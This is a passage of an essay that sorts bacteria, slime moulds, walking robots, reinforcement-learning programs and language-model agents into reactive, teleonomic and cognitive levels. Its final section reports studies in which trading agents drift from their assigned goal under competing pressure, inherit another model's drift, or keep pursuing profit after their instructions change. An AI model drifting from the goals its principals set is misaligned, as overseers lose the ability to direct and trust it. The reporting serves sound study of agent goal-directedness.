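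The approach can easily become too broad. Some of its supporters identify cognition with life, and Bechtel and Bich object that this can't separate cognition from an organism's other interactions with its surroundings. Bechtel and Bich count an activity as cognitive only if it involves a control mechanism, which determines when and how a production mechanism does basic work such as making proteins or turning a flagellum. In chemotaxis, the flagella are the production mechanism, and the receptors and their associated proteins are the control mechanism.

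On this account, a control mechanism makes a decision by measuring conditions, evaluating them by a norm and selecting a way of operating. The norm can lie in how the mechanism is built, without the cell representing it, as long as the organism makes and repairs the mechanism and the mechanism helps keep the organism alive. *E. coli* combines readings from several types of receptor, takes its energy supply into account and changes its receptor numbers when other bacteria are present. No master controller supervises all the cell's control mechanisms.

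Bechtel and Bich's account requires too little of a decision. Their simplest example is a single enzyme whose activity changes when a molecule binds to a second site on it. If the enzyme decides, then a thermostat also measures, evaluates and selects. The thermostat is excluded because it doesn't build or maintain itself. Like Bich's account of goals, this requirement determines whose goal a system serves but not whether the system represents anything.

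### A clock that runs without daylight

Bechtel and Bich give a stronger example from a different group of bacteria, the cyanobacteria. These live by photosynthesis, and some also take nitrogen from the air. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which damages the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so some species fix nitrogen at night.

In an experiment on *Cyanothece*, a freshwater cyanobacterium, bacteria that had grown in constant light fixed nitrogen at any time. After a period of alternating light and dark, they fixed it only during the dark phase, and they kept to this schedule when the experimenters returned them to constant light. This showed that they weren't simply responding to darkness. But they may not have learned the rhythm from scratch, because each cell could already have had a running clock that the dark periods only synchronized with the others.

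Researchers have since worked out such a clock in another species, *Synechococcus elongatus*. It uses three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. Over about 24 hours, two sites on KaiC gain and lose phosphate in a fixed order:

| Sites carrying phosphate | Time of day |
|---|---|
| Neither | Early morning |
| First only | Late afternoon |
| Both | Early evening |
| Second only | Late night |

The cycle continues in a test tube containing only the three proteins and ATP, the cell's energy carrier. In the living cell, it raises the activity of about 170 genes at one time of day and lowers it at another. The cell has no light receptor for setting the clock, so it uses the chemical changes that occur when photosynthesis stops. These changes don't occur in constant light, but successive generations still kept the rhythm for two weeks, the longest anyone measured.

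Here an internal state corresponds to the time of day and guides the cell when the usual cue is missing. The state is much more decoupled from the stimulus than in chemotaxis. It can also be wrong, for example when it corresponds to late night while the lights are on, and the next real darkness corrects it.

The clock is much less decoupled from its responses. It affects many genes, but each phase favours the same ones every day. Other mechanisms also control gene expression, so the cell can combine the time of day with information about nutrients or toxins. Nobody has shown that the cell can use the time of day for anything new. The clock therefore falls between the teleonomic and cognitive levels.

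Bechtel and Bich use the example of the clock to argue against Barandiaran and Moreno, who hold that cognition requires activity with its own norms, beyond those of metabolism. The example shows that an internal model doesn't need neurons. But the clock mainly schedules the cell's metabolism, so it is poor evidence for a separate set of norms.

### Agents, and a continuum

Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, thinks both sides wrongly assume that an agent must be cognitive. If that were true, bacteria would have to be either mere automata or fully cognitive. Fulda finds them too adaptive to be automata, but too limited to be fully cognitive because they lack a cognitive agent's open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. He therefore defines agency as the ability to respond to affordances, which are the opportunities for action in an agent's surroundings. Bacteria have this ability, so on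 his account they are agents without cognition.

Fulda's position resembles the teleonomic level, with two differences. A thermostat can be teleonomic, but Fulda contrasts bacteria with machines. His standard for cognition is also much higher than decoupling. A rat that passes a devaluation test has used a stored expectation about food, but it is debatable whether the rat was responding to a rational norm.

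Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, rejects the border between teleonomic and cognitive systems. He treats "cognitive" as a position on a continuum and proposes comparing systems by their "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time whose events a system can measure and try to affect. A tick's cone is small. A dog remembers a good deal but can't care about what will happen next month in the next town, while people plan decades ahead. Chemotaxis is an early step on this continuum, because a delay in sensing gives the cell a memory that helps it anticipate.

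Levin judges descriptions by whether they lead to better predictions and new experiments, which is a reasonable standard, and the continuum makes it possible to compare very different systems. But how much time a system takes into account is a poor guide to how it works. Segall and colleagues report that *E. coli* mutants without a working version of the signalling protein CheZ give weight to at least the last 40 seconds. Their memory is about ten times as long as normal because of this defect, and it would be strange to call them more cognitive for it.

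Anticipation alone is no better as a measure. In 2015, Wang and colleagues reported that some wild yeasts begin preparing to digest the sugar galactose while they still have glucose, the sugar they prefer, in some cases 3.8 hours before the glucose runs out. Falling glucose triggers this preparation, so it could still be a single fixed response to a present stimulus.

### Which disagreements are about facts

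Much of the dispute is about the word "cognitive". Bechtel and Bich apply it to control that keeps an organism alive, Bogdan to any guidance towards goals, and Fulda to responsiveness to reasons. They could agree about every protein in a cell climbing a gradient and still disagree about whether the cell was cognitive, so no experiment on *E. coli* could settle the question.

Experiments can answer other questions, such as whether a bacterium can use a single stored state for several purposes. If a cyanobacterium's response to a toxin depended on how long remained until dawn, and changed appropriately when dawn came to signal something new, that would be good evidence for cognitive control. Another question is whether a cell can apply new information about an outcome. If a nutrient became harmful to *E. coli* in one place, and the cell then ignored that nutrient's gradient somewhere else without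 consuming it again, this would be a bacterial version of outcome devaluation. The cell's four-second memory for concentration wouldn't explain it.

The case for calling bacteria teleonomic would be stronger if their apparent memories turned out to be simple traces tied to one response. It also matters whether a response changes within one cell or over generations. In 2008 Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported that *E. coli* reduces aerobic respiration before oxygen runs low. Natural selection could have produced this response without any individual cell having to learn it.

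### Learning in single cells

The clearest evidence that individual cells change with experience comes from organisms larger and more complex than bacteria. *Stentor*, a single-celled, trumpet-shaped pond organism, habituates, responding less and less to a repeated stimulus. If something harmful keeps happening, it eventually detaches from its surface and swims away. Farnsworth notes that while it searches for a new site, it ignores stimuli that would normally produce a response. The same stimulus can therefore have different effects depending on the cell's internal state. Farnsworth considers this a form of action selection, which places *Stentor* at the second level of his scale, though he adds that the molecular mechanism is unknown.

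Habituation by itself is weak evidence of a representation. It requires only that a response become harder to trigger, and the organism may not be able to use that change for anything else. Kunita and colleagues (2016) found slightly more complex behavior in *Tetrahymena*, a swimming single-celled organism, which seemed to remember the boundaries of a confined space after swimming in it. The mechanism they proposed resembles the chemotaxis system with an added strain sensor at the front of the cell. If that is right, collisions may still affect how the cell swims afterwards without the cell having a map of the walls.

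Slime moulds, which can grow into a single giant cell, show how much the mechanism behind a behaviour matters when classifying it. They learn to cross bridges containing salt to reach food. Levin notes that they store the salt itself in their bodies, and he classes this memory as direct and not representational, even though the behaviour looks like learning that the salt is harmless.

A 2008 experiment by Saigusa and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They exposed slime moulds to dry conditions at regular intervals. Afterwards, in favourable conditions, the moulds slowed down at about the time the next dry spell would have come. There was no dry air to trigger this, so some internal state must have encoded the interval. Like the cyanobacterial clock, this state worked without its cue, but the experimenters had chosen its rhythm. The experiment tested only one response, slowing down. If a slime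 mould also used the interval to time its crossing of an exposed surface, the state would be decoupled from its response as well as its stimulus.

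## Classifying thermostats, robots and learning programs

Biologists have to infer what a slime mould's internal states stand for, but engineers can often open a machine or read its program, so they have a better chance of seeing what each loop does.

### A lamp and a thermostat

A street lamp that comes on at dusk is reactive, like the heater with an outdoor thermometer. Its light sensor sits on top, where the light from the bulb can't reach it. If the bulb ages and the street gets darker, the sensor's reading doesn't change, so the lamp doesn't compensate.

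Suppose an electrician moves the lamp's sensor below the bulb and replaces the switch with a dimmer that raises the power whenever the reading is too low. The lamp now makes up for an ageing bulb, so it is teleonomic with respect to the light at the sensor, just as a thermostat is with respect to its temperature reading. The parts are almost the same as before, so a list of parts isn't enough to classify a machine.

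### A robot that walks without a plan

A behaviour-based robot has many small controllers that link sensors to movements, with no central plan. In *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems*, Schilling and Cruse (2017) add the ability to plan to a robot of this kind. They start with Walknet, a controller for six-legged walking based on experiments with stick insects.

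Each leg has its own controller with two main modules. One swings the leg forward through the air, and the other pushes it back while it carries weight. The two modules inhibit each other, so only one is active at a time. Touching the ground switches a leg from swinging to pushing, and reaching a rear position switches it back. Neighbouring legs also influence each other's timing. For example, a middle leg delays its swing while the leg behind it is in the air. The gait results from these local rules and from the way the ground and the body connect the legs, without anyone programming it as a whole.

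Walknet contains loops at two levels. The switch from swinging to pushing is reactive when considered on its own, because contact triggers it and nothing corrects it. The swing is teleonomic, because the module compares the leg's joint angles with stored target angles and can still bring the leg to the target if something knocks it off its path.

Walking as a whole is teleonomic too. In 100 simulated runs, Schilling and Cruse made one randomly chosen leg land about 5 cm (a third of a normal step) too far forward. The robot never became unstable, and in most runs it returned to a regular gait after one more step.

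Schilling and Cruse call all of this "reactive". They use the word for systems that can apply a stored movement only in the context it belongs to, whether or not the movement involves feedback.

### How ReaCog plans

Some postures defeat Walknet. Suppose the left middle leg and the right hind leg have both landed too far forward, and the left hind leg is about to lift. Too little support remains at the back, so the robot would topple over backwards. ReaCog, the extended controller, deals with this in five steps:

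1. A stability sensor registers that lifting the leg would make the robot fall.
2. A switch disconnects the leg controllers from the motors and connects them to an internal model of the body. The real body stands still.
3. Activity spreads from the place in the network that corresponds to the troubled leg, with some random noise added. Movements compete for selection, and ReaCog excludes those that are already active or that it has already tried.
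4. The controllers carry out the winning movement on the body model, for about four seconds of simulated walking. If the model becomes unstable, ReaCog resets it to the robot's real posture and selects another movement.
5. If the model stays upright, the switch reconnects the motors and the robot performs the movement. If this goes wrong, the search starts again.

In Schilling and Cruse's example, ReaCog first tried pushing with the left hind leg, and the model became unstable. It then tried swinging the left middle leg backwards, which isn't part of forward walking. The model stayed upright. The robot also stayed upright when it made the same movement, and it soon returned to a stable gait.

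Schilling and Cruse also ran 100 simulations in which two randomly chosen legs landed too far forward. Walknet's ordinary rules coped with 92 of these. In the other eight, the robot became unstable, and ReaCog found a solution every time. In two of the eight, slowing down was enough because it gave a leg that was already swinging time to land, so only six runs needed a rearrangement of the legs. Six runs is a small number, and the robot existed only in simulation, but this is still a good demonstration that a small network can plan, which is what they set out to show.

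The planning loop is cognitive because it uses states that represent postures the robot isn't in and may never adopt. The body model also helps calculate how the legs on the ground should move during normal walking. The controller in effect pulls the model forward by its head and copies the resulting joint angles. The model is then part of a teleonomic loop, because it follows the robot's present posture and is used for its present movement. The same network belongs to different levels at different times, depending on where the switch sends the motor commands.

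ReaCog models its own body but not the obstacles around it. It doesn't represent staying upright as a goal that it could weigh against another goal, since the stability sensor only starts and stops the search. It also doesn't store solutions, so if the same awkward posture came up again, it would have to search again.

### Programs that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and changes itself to get more reward. A model-free learner, like the model-free chooser at the two levers, can end up reactive or teleonomic. One that has learned which of two buttons gives more reward may press that button whenever a light comes on, which is reactive. One that has learned to balance a pole on a moving cart reads the pole's angle and pushes the cart to correct any tilt. If someone nudges the pole, the program brings it back, so the program is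 teleonomic with respect to the angle. During training, a slower loop also uses the difference between expected and actual reward to correct the program's stored values. This loop stops when the engineers stop the training.

Even a planner with a learned model can be hard to classify as cognitive. DreamerV3 is a well-known example. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) present the program in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and, to their knowledge, was the first to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples or a hand-made series of easier tasks.

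DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks. The world model compresses the program's input into a short code and predicts the next code and reward from past codes and actions. Given five images and a list of the actions that followed, it can predict the next 45 images. The critic estimates how much reward each situation will eventually bring. The actor chooses the actions, and learns to do so entirely from sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates.

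Hafner and colleagues note, however, that when the trained program plays, the actor chooses each action "without lookahead", meaning that it doesn't first predict the results of its options. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore classes the Dreamer programs as background planners, which use their model to improve the actor between actions. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with decision-time planning, in which a program uses its model to compare possible futures before it acts. MuZero, for example, searches through possible moves with a model it has learned.

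The difference matters in unfamiliar situations. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), background planners often need less experience than model-free learners but are just as brittle in situations unlike those they trained on.

Outcome devaluation would probably show the same thing. Suppose diamonds became worthless and the engineers updated only the part of the world model that predicts reward. If DreamerV3 went straight back to the game, the actor would still dig for diamonds. If the engineers first let the actor train on the updated world model's predictions, it could stop digging without ever collecting a worthless diamond.

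The training loop is cognitive because it evaluates situations that haven't happened. The acting loop is harder to classify. The actor receives the world model's current state, which carries information forward from earlier images. If that state records a cave that is now out of view, and the actor uses that record to return to it, the acting loop is also cognitive, even though it doesn't plan. An experimenter could test this by altering the record of the cave and seeing whether the actor goes somewhere else.

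### Planning in a program trained without a model

Conversely, a program can plan even though nobody gave it a model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Researchers already knew that networks of this design play better with extra time before the first move, which looks like planning but could have another cause.

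Bush and colleagues required three things of a planner. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. The probes performed far better than similar ones given only the board. Each had just 160 adjustable numbers, so they are unlikely to have computed the solutions themselves.

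The squares' predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and built a longer one. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

Probes can pick up information that a network doesn't use, so the last step was to change the plans. Bush and colleagues designed two kinds of board, 200 of each, all with a short route and a long one. They altered the activity for squares on the short route to mean "never", and the activity at the start of the long route to point along it. They tried this in each of the network's three layers. An attempt counted as a success if the player solved the puzzle by the long route.

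| What the change was meant to redirect | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | 95% (random change: 34%) | 90% (30%) | 99% (28%) |
| A box | 56% (32%) | 73% (31%) | 81% (4%) |

The first-layer result for boxes is fairly weak, because random changes of the same size worked surprisingly often and their success varied widely. The other results are strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is less rigorous, because it comes mostly from examples of routes changing on particular boards.

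Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found 59 channels, each a grid of units matching the board, that store future moves. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

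Taufeeque and colleagues also found part of a model in the connections between channels. Some connections pass activity from one square to the square a push would lead to. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a blocked route and removes it, so that another route can replace it. This considerably strengthens the case for evaluation because it shows how a predicted obstacle changes the plan.

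The Sokoban network is cognitive because it stores pushes that it will make much later, and changing those stored pushes changes what it does. A program's training method doesn't determine its level. DreamerV3 trained with an explicit model but acts without lookahead, while the Sokoban network trained without one and plans as it plays. Nobody knows how common this kind of planning is. Bush and colleagues found signs of it in a network of a different design and in a second game, but they leave open whether programs in general learn to plan this way.

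The network plans with a representation of the situation, but its goal is much less flexible. The targets' value seems to be built into the network's fixed connections, so an experimenter has no obvious way to devalue a target. An outcome devaluation test might therefore have missed the network's planning.

### Textbook types of agent

Programmers have their own classifications. The best known comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, summarises its five types:

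- Simple reactive agents apply rules to what they currently sense and have no memory.
- Model-based agents keep track of the state of their surroundings.
- Goal-based agents use search and planning to reach particular objectives.
- Utility-based agents compare outcomes by how desirable they are.
- Learning agents improve with experience.

The table below applies these descriptions, as well as the three levels, to the machines discussed so far.

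| Machine and loop | Level | Reason | Textbook type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street lamp with a shielded sensor | Reactive | Its light never reaches its sensor | Simple reactive |
| Thermostat | Teleonomic | It corrects the room's temperature but can't use its target for anything else | Simple reactive |
| Walknet | Teleonomic, with reactive triggers | It recovers its gait after a misplaced step | Model-based, if it uses the body model |
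| ReaCog, while searching | Cognitive | It tests movements on a model of its body | Goal-based |
| Model-free pole balancer, after training | Teleonomic | It corrects the tilt but doesn't predict outcomes | Simple reactive |
| DreamerV3, while training | Cognitive | It learns from imagined sequences | Learning |
| DreamerV3, while acting | Teleonomic, or cognitive if it uses its memory of things out of view | It has a memory but doesn't look ahead | Model-based |
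| Sokoban network | Cognitive | Its stored plans guide its moves | Goal-based |

The textbook scheme puts the lamp and the thermostat in the same type because neither needs a memory. It classifies agents by what happens between their sensors and their actions, but these two machines differ in what happens outside them, namely whether the action affects what the sensor detects. Checking for memory can't replace this test, since *E. coli* has a memory and is still teleonomic.

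Learning fits awkwardly at the end of the list, since a learning agent can also belong to any of the other types. In *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents*, Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2009) avoid this problem with seven separate classifications, based on learning, cognition, movement, interaction, autonomy, cooperation and type of algorithm. Their cognitive classification runs from reflex agents through model-based and inference-based agents to agents that predict and agents that evaluate. They add that prediction need not involve inference. ReaCog fits this description because it predicts a fall by running a model, without reasoning about falling.

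Their scheme also covers the heater on a timer, which they would call "inactive" because it does the same thing whatever happens around it. But none of the seven classifications is based on feedback. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic model reflex agents as automata without memory, such as decision tables, which describes both the lamp and a simple thermostat. Neither scheme can therefore replace the disturbance test for separating reactive from teleonomic systems. Both are more useful within the cognitive level, where they distinguish planning from comparing outcomes by their desirability.

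### A table that copies a planner

Suppose somebody runs a planning robot through every possible series of sensor readings and records its actions in a table. A second robot then looks up its actions in this table. The two robots behave identically for every series the table covers, so no behavioural test within that range, not even a devaluation test, can tell them apart.

The table would be enormous. If the robot's sensor has 10 possible readings, there are 100 possible series of two readings and 10²⁰ possible series of 20. A rat is very unlikely to contain such a table, so flexible behaviour in many new situations is still good evidence of planning. A smaller collection of rules of thumb is a more plausible alternative to planning, and that possibility led Bush and colleagues to look inside their network.

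An experimenter could tell the two robots apart by changing what each one stores. Changing one entry in the table changes one action after one series of readings, while a change to the planner's stored route alters a whole series of later actions, which still fit together. The table has no state that represents the route, so it isn't cognitive by the criterion of decoupling, even though someone needed a planner to write it.

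The difference between the table and the planner matters when the robot meets a series of readings longer than any in the table, because the planner can still work out what to do. It doesn't matter to someone who only needs predictions within the table's range, where the table predicts everything the planner does.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how little a system's behaviour reveals about its goals. In it, a theorist knows a system's complete policy, meaning how likely the system would be to take each action after any series of inputs. The theorist describes an environment that the system might "believe" it is in and an event that counts as success. If the policy gives the highest possible chance of success in that environment, the theorist may attribute that belief and goal to the system.

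Many combinations of beliefs and desires usually fit a system's behaviour. A robot that always turns left at a fork might want an apple and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid a dog and believe it is on the right. Every system fits at least one such description, though it may be trivial, because any behaviour is as good as possible if the goal is met whatever the system does.

Requiring the beliefs to stay consistent over time doesn't help either. McGregor and colleagues show that if a description fits a system now, an updated version will fit after the next input, at least when the system has no limits on memory. The update follows the usual rules of probability, but also assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet.

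Under some descriptions, only one policy is best. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such a description if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that its inputs fully determine its actions. The street lamp, a deterministic planner and the table that copies the planner all have one, so having one does not show that a system is a real agent.

These results show that finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour is not enough to place it at the cognitive level. The disturbance test is less exposed to this problem because its last step requires the tester to find and block the sensor. The results don't show that goals are unreal. McGregor and colleagues study what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and they deliberately leave open whether a true agent has to meet further conditions.

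### Whose goal is it?

When a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, the goal could be the thermostat's or the householder's, and definitions of an agent differ on this. In Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's definition, which Botti quotes, an agent acts to meet its "design objectives". In Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's, which Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic quote, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda".

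One argument for attributing a thermostat's goal to its designer or user is that the thermostat loses nothing if the room gets cold, while the householder shivers. In *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024) list three conditions for agency in living things: the system must define its own individuality, be the active source of what it does in its environment, and regulate its activity by norms. A thermostat arguably meets the second, since it switches the heating on and off. But a manufacturer decided where the device begins and ends, and a householder decides which temperature is right. ReaCog comes slightly closer, because staying upright may protect it from damage, but it doesn't build or repair itself, and its engineers chose stability as its norm.

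A goal set by something else may still belong to the system that pursues it. *E. coli*, for example, inherited its goals and can't change them, but if finding food is anyone's goal, it is the bacterium's.

A learning program can pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. For example, a network was trained to play Sokoban with a reward that subtracted 0.1 points for every step, which favours short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity storing the network's plans doesn't reflect route length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Its designers had to examine the network to learn this, since they couldn't have inferred it from the reward.

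This argument is weaker than it looks. A badly calibrated thermostat may hold a room at 22 degrees when the dial is at 20, and that difference also has to be discovered by measurement. Most people would say the thermostat was failing to meet the householder's goal, not that it had a goal of its own. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves describe the difference in their network as benign.

The dispute seems to combine two questions. The first is which state the machine maintains, and the disturbance test is enough to determine that. The faulty thermostat, for example, maintains 22 degrees, whatever anyone intended. The second is who decides what counts as failure and who is worse off when it happens, and for all the machines described here, the answer to both is people.

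The three-level scheme calls a machine "teleonomic" if it keeps to a particular state, whether or not anything is good or bad for the machine itself. If the label also required that something be good or bad for the machine, no thermostat or walking robot would qualify, and there would be no word for what separates a thermostat from a street lamp.

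## Classifying language models and the agents built on them

People use one name, such as GPT or Claude, for a trained network, the chatbot that uses it to write long answers, and programs that use it to carry out tasks. These three systems contain different loops, so they can belong to different levels.

### One network, three systems

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a piece of text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) calls it a stateless function, since each calculation depends only on the text it receives. The output of a calculation can't affect that calculation's input, so the loop is open, as it is for a street lamp whose sensor is shielded from the lamp's own light.

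To write a long answer, a computer picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each output becomes part of the next input, creating a feedback loop. If a calculation includes a wrong number, the network can correct it in later tokens.

An agent program also acts on things outside the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model and a harness, the code that prepares the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. A coding agent might change a file, run a test, read the error message and change the file again.

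| System | Loop | What it might control | A suitable disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network producing one token | Open | Nothing | A changed word in the input, which nothing corrects |
| The model writing a long answer | Through the growing text | Whether the answer fits the question | A wrong step that an experimenter inserts |
| An agent program | Through tools and their results | The state of a task, such as whether some code passes its tests | A file or tool that changes without notice |

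The last step of the disturbance test is to block the sensor, which is easy with an agent program because an experimenter can withhold the tools' results. If the agent fixes a fault only when it can read the error message, it is using feedback.

### Changing the surroundings without warning

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, changed the conditions in which agents work when they act by typing commands into a computer. They took tasks a model had already solved and looked for an assumption behind the solution, for example that the agent could write to a certain folder. They then broke the assumption, perhaps by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the marking. They kept a change only if the original solution now failed and an adapted one still worked.

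Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. An agent that only replayed the original solution would have failed every changed task. Most of the remaining successes therefore probably involved correction, though some agents may have happened to take a route that the change didn't affect.

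Like the heaters, the agents resisted disturbances to different degrees. GPT-5.5 kept about 90% of its success rate on the third set, while GPT-OSS-120B kept only 37% on the first. GPT-5.5 had an advantage because Singh and colleagues also used it to create the changes and kept only tasks it could solve.

Telling the agents what had changed recovered much of the loss, though they had often already seen evidence of the change while working. The weaker agents tended to repeat the approach that had failed and then give up. Their sensors worked, but detecting an error didn't reliably lead them to act differently.

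*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents by giving them several tools for the same job and secretly changing which ones were reliable. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools. Frontier models kept calling the reliable tools along with the unreliable ones. Calling both is a sensible hedge, but it's weaker evidence of feedback than dropping the unreliable tools would have been.

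A poor result can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this measure:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm and that the model's towers average 17 cm, but would average 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is the whole task. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67.

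These numbers are invented, but the models tested did show this kind of carelessness. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most were not fully goal-directed. The best two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did very well on a building task in which one action in five went wrong at random. The models are now old, so their scores matter less than the method. But the method can't distinguish a teleonomic system from a cognitive one, because a thermostat that did everything it could would also score 1.

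### When the disturbance reaches the target

A thermostat keeps its target separate from its readings, so a cold draught can't change the target. An agent built on a language model usually receives both as text. Its goal is in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the beginning, and everything it reads later is added to the same text. A disturbance can therefore change the agent's goal as well as its progress towards it.

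*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether agents kept to an assigned goal in a stock-trading simulation. Each agent had a goal, such as making a profit, while other messages pressed it towards a competing one. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted to some extent. One apparent cause was that, as the text grew, they became more likely to continue patterns already in it.

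Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably over 30 steps of pressure to invest in low-emission companies instead of profitable ones. Menon and colleagues then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure earlier, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

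This seriously weakens the case for calling these agents teleonomic with respect to their stated goal. The instructions hadn't changed, and a feedback loop should have corrected an error like the inherited investments. But the result doesn't apply to every model, and some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini had trouble following the goal fully until the prompt stated that it had to use the whole budget, including shares it already held.

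### Making an outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation, a test psychologists use on rats, can be adapted for an agent program. Suppose a user asks an agent to translate a pump manual for one customer and then, if there is time, a fan manual for another. Halfway through the pump manual, the agent reads in a news feed that the pump customer has gone out of business. Nobody tells it to stop or comments on its work.

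| Level | If a page of the pump manual goes missing | If the pump customer closes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Translates whichever page comes next | Carries on |
| Teleonomic | Looks for another copy of the page | Carries on |
| Cognitive | Looks for another copy while the manual is worth finishing | Switches to the fan manual |

The news has to be indirect, because even a very simple program can obey the word "stop". A second agent should read that an unrelated company has closed, to check that bad news alone doesn't disrupt the work. The facts should also be unusual, because models learn from enormous amounts of text, which must include many stories about cancelled orders, and an agent could pass by following a familiar pattern.

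Published experiments come fairly close to this test. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version that reasons at length before acting usually switched. Changing the prompt is more like turning a thermostat's dial than spoiling a rat's food, so a pass shows only that the agent uses its current target. The failures are more informative, because they suggest the agent's own past actions influenced it more than its instructions did.

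People also change their minds during ordinary conversations. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) covers 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel in which this happens. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much old requests interfere with new ones. A simulated user might ask for a program in one language and later choose another, or add a condition and then withdraw it. In the hardest version, eight models fully solved 18% to 26% of the tasks, compared with 58% to 64% when they received the final request all at once.

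The length of the conversation explains little of this. The average score was 0.778 for a single request, 0.734 for a longer conversation without changes of mind, and 0.469 for one with changes of mind and the same number of turns. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues added a correct list of the current requirements to the old conversation, which raised a model's score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the result for a single request. Old requests therefore seem to affect the answer even when the model has an accurate statement of what the user now wants.

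In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman varied how much the outcome at stake was worth to the model itself. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted 94% of its choices in new pairs. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won.

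If these preferences worked as incentives, the models should have written better for a prize they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know about the prizes preferred the pieces written for those prizes only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models had room to improve, since simply urging them to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest. However, the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, and some outcomes did affect their work. When the prize would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work to work written with no prize only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes instead of taking them from each model's ranking, so the lower preference could be a general effect of training models to avoid harm.

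### Maps and plans inside the network

Researchers have also looked for representations inside language models, as they did with the Sokoban network. One well-known study trained a small language model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model developed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions.

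In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a language model plans rhyming verse. Before the model started the second line of a couplet, its internal activity included candidates for the rhyming word. When the researchers suppressed one candidate, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. This is good evidence of a decoupled state, because a rhyme still several words away affected the words the model wrote before it. However, the plan covers only one line.

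Arghal and colleagues looked for longer plans in GPT-OSS-20B by having it move one step at a time to a goal square in mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, but a key affected it even though there was no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The model may have learned in training that keys matter in games, which would make its approach to the key partly reactive.

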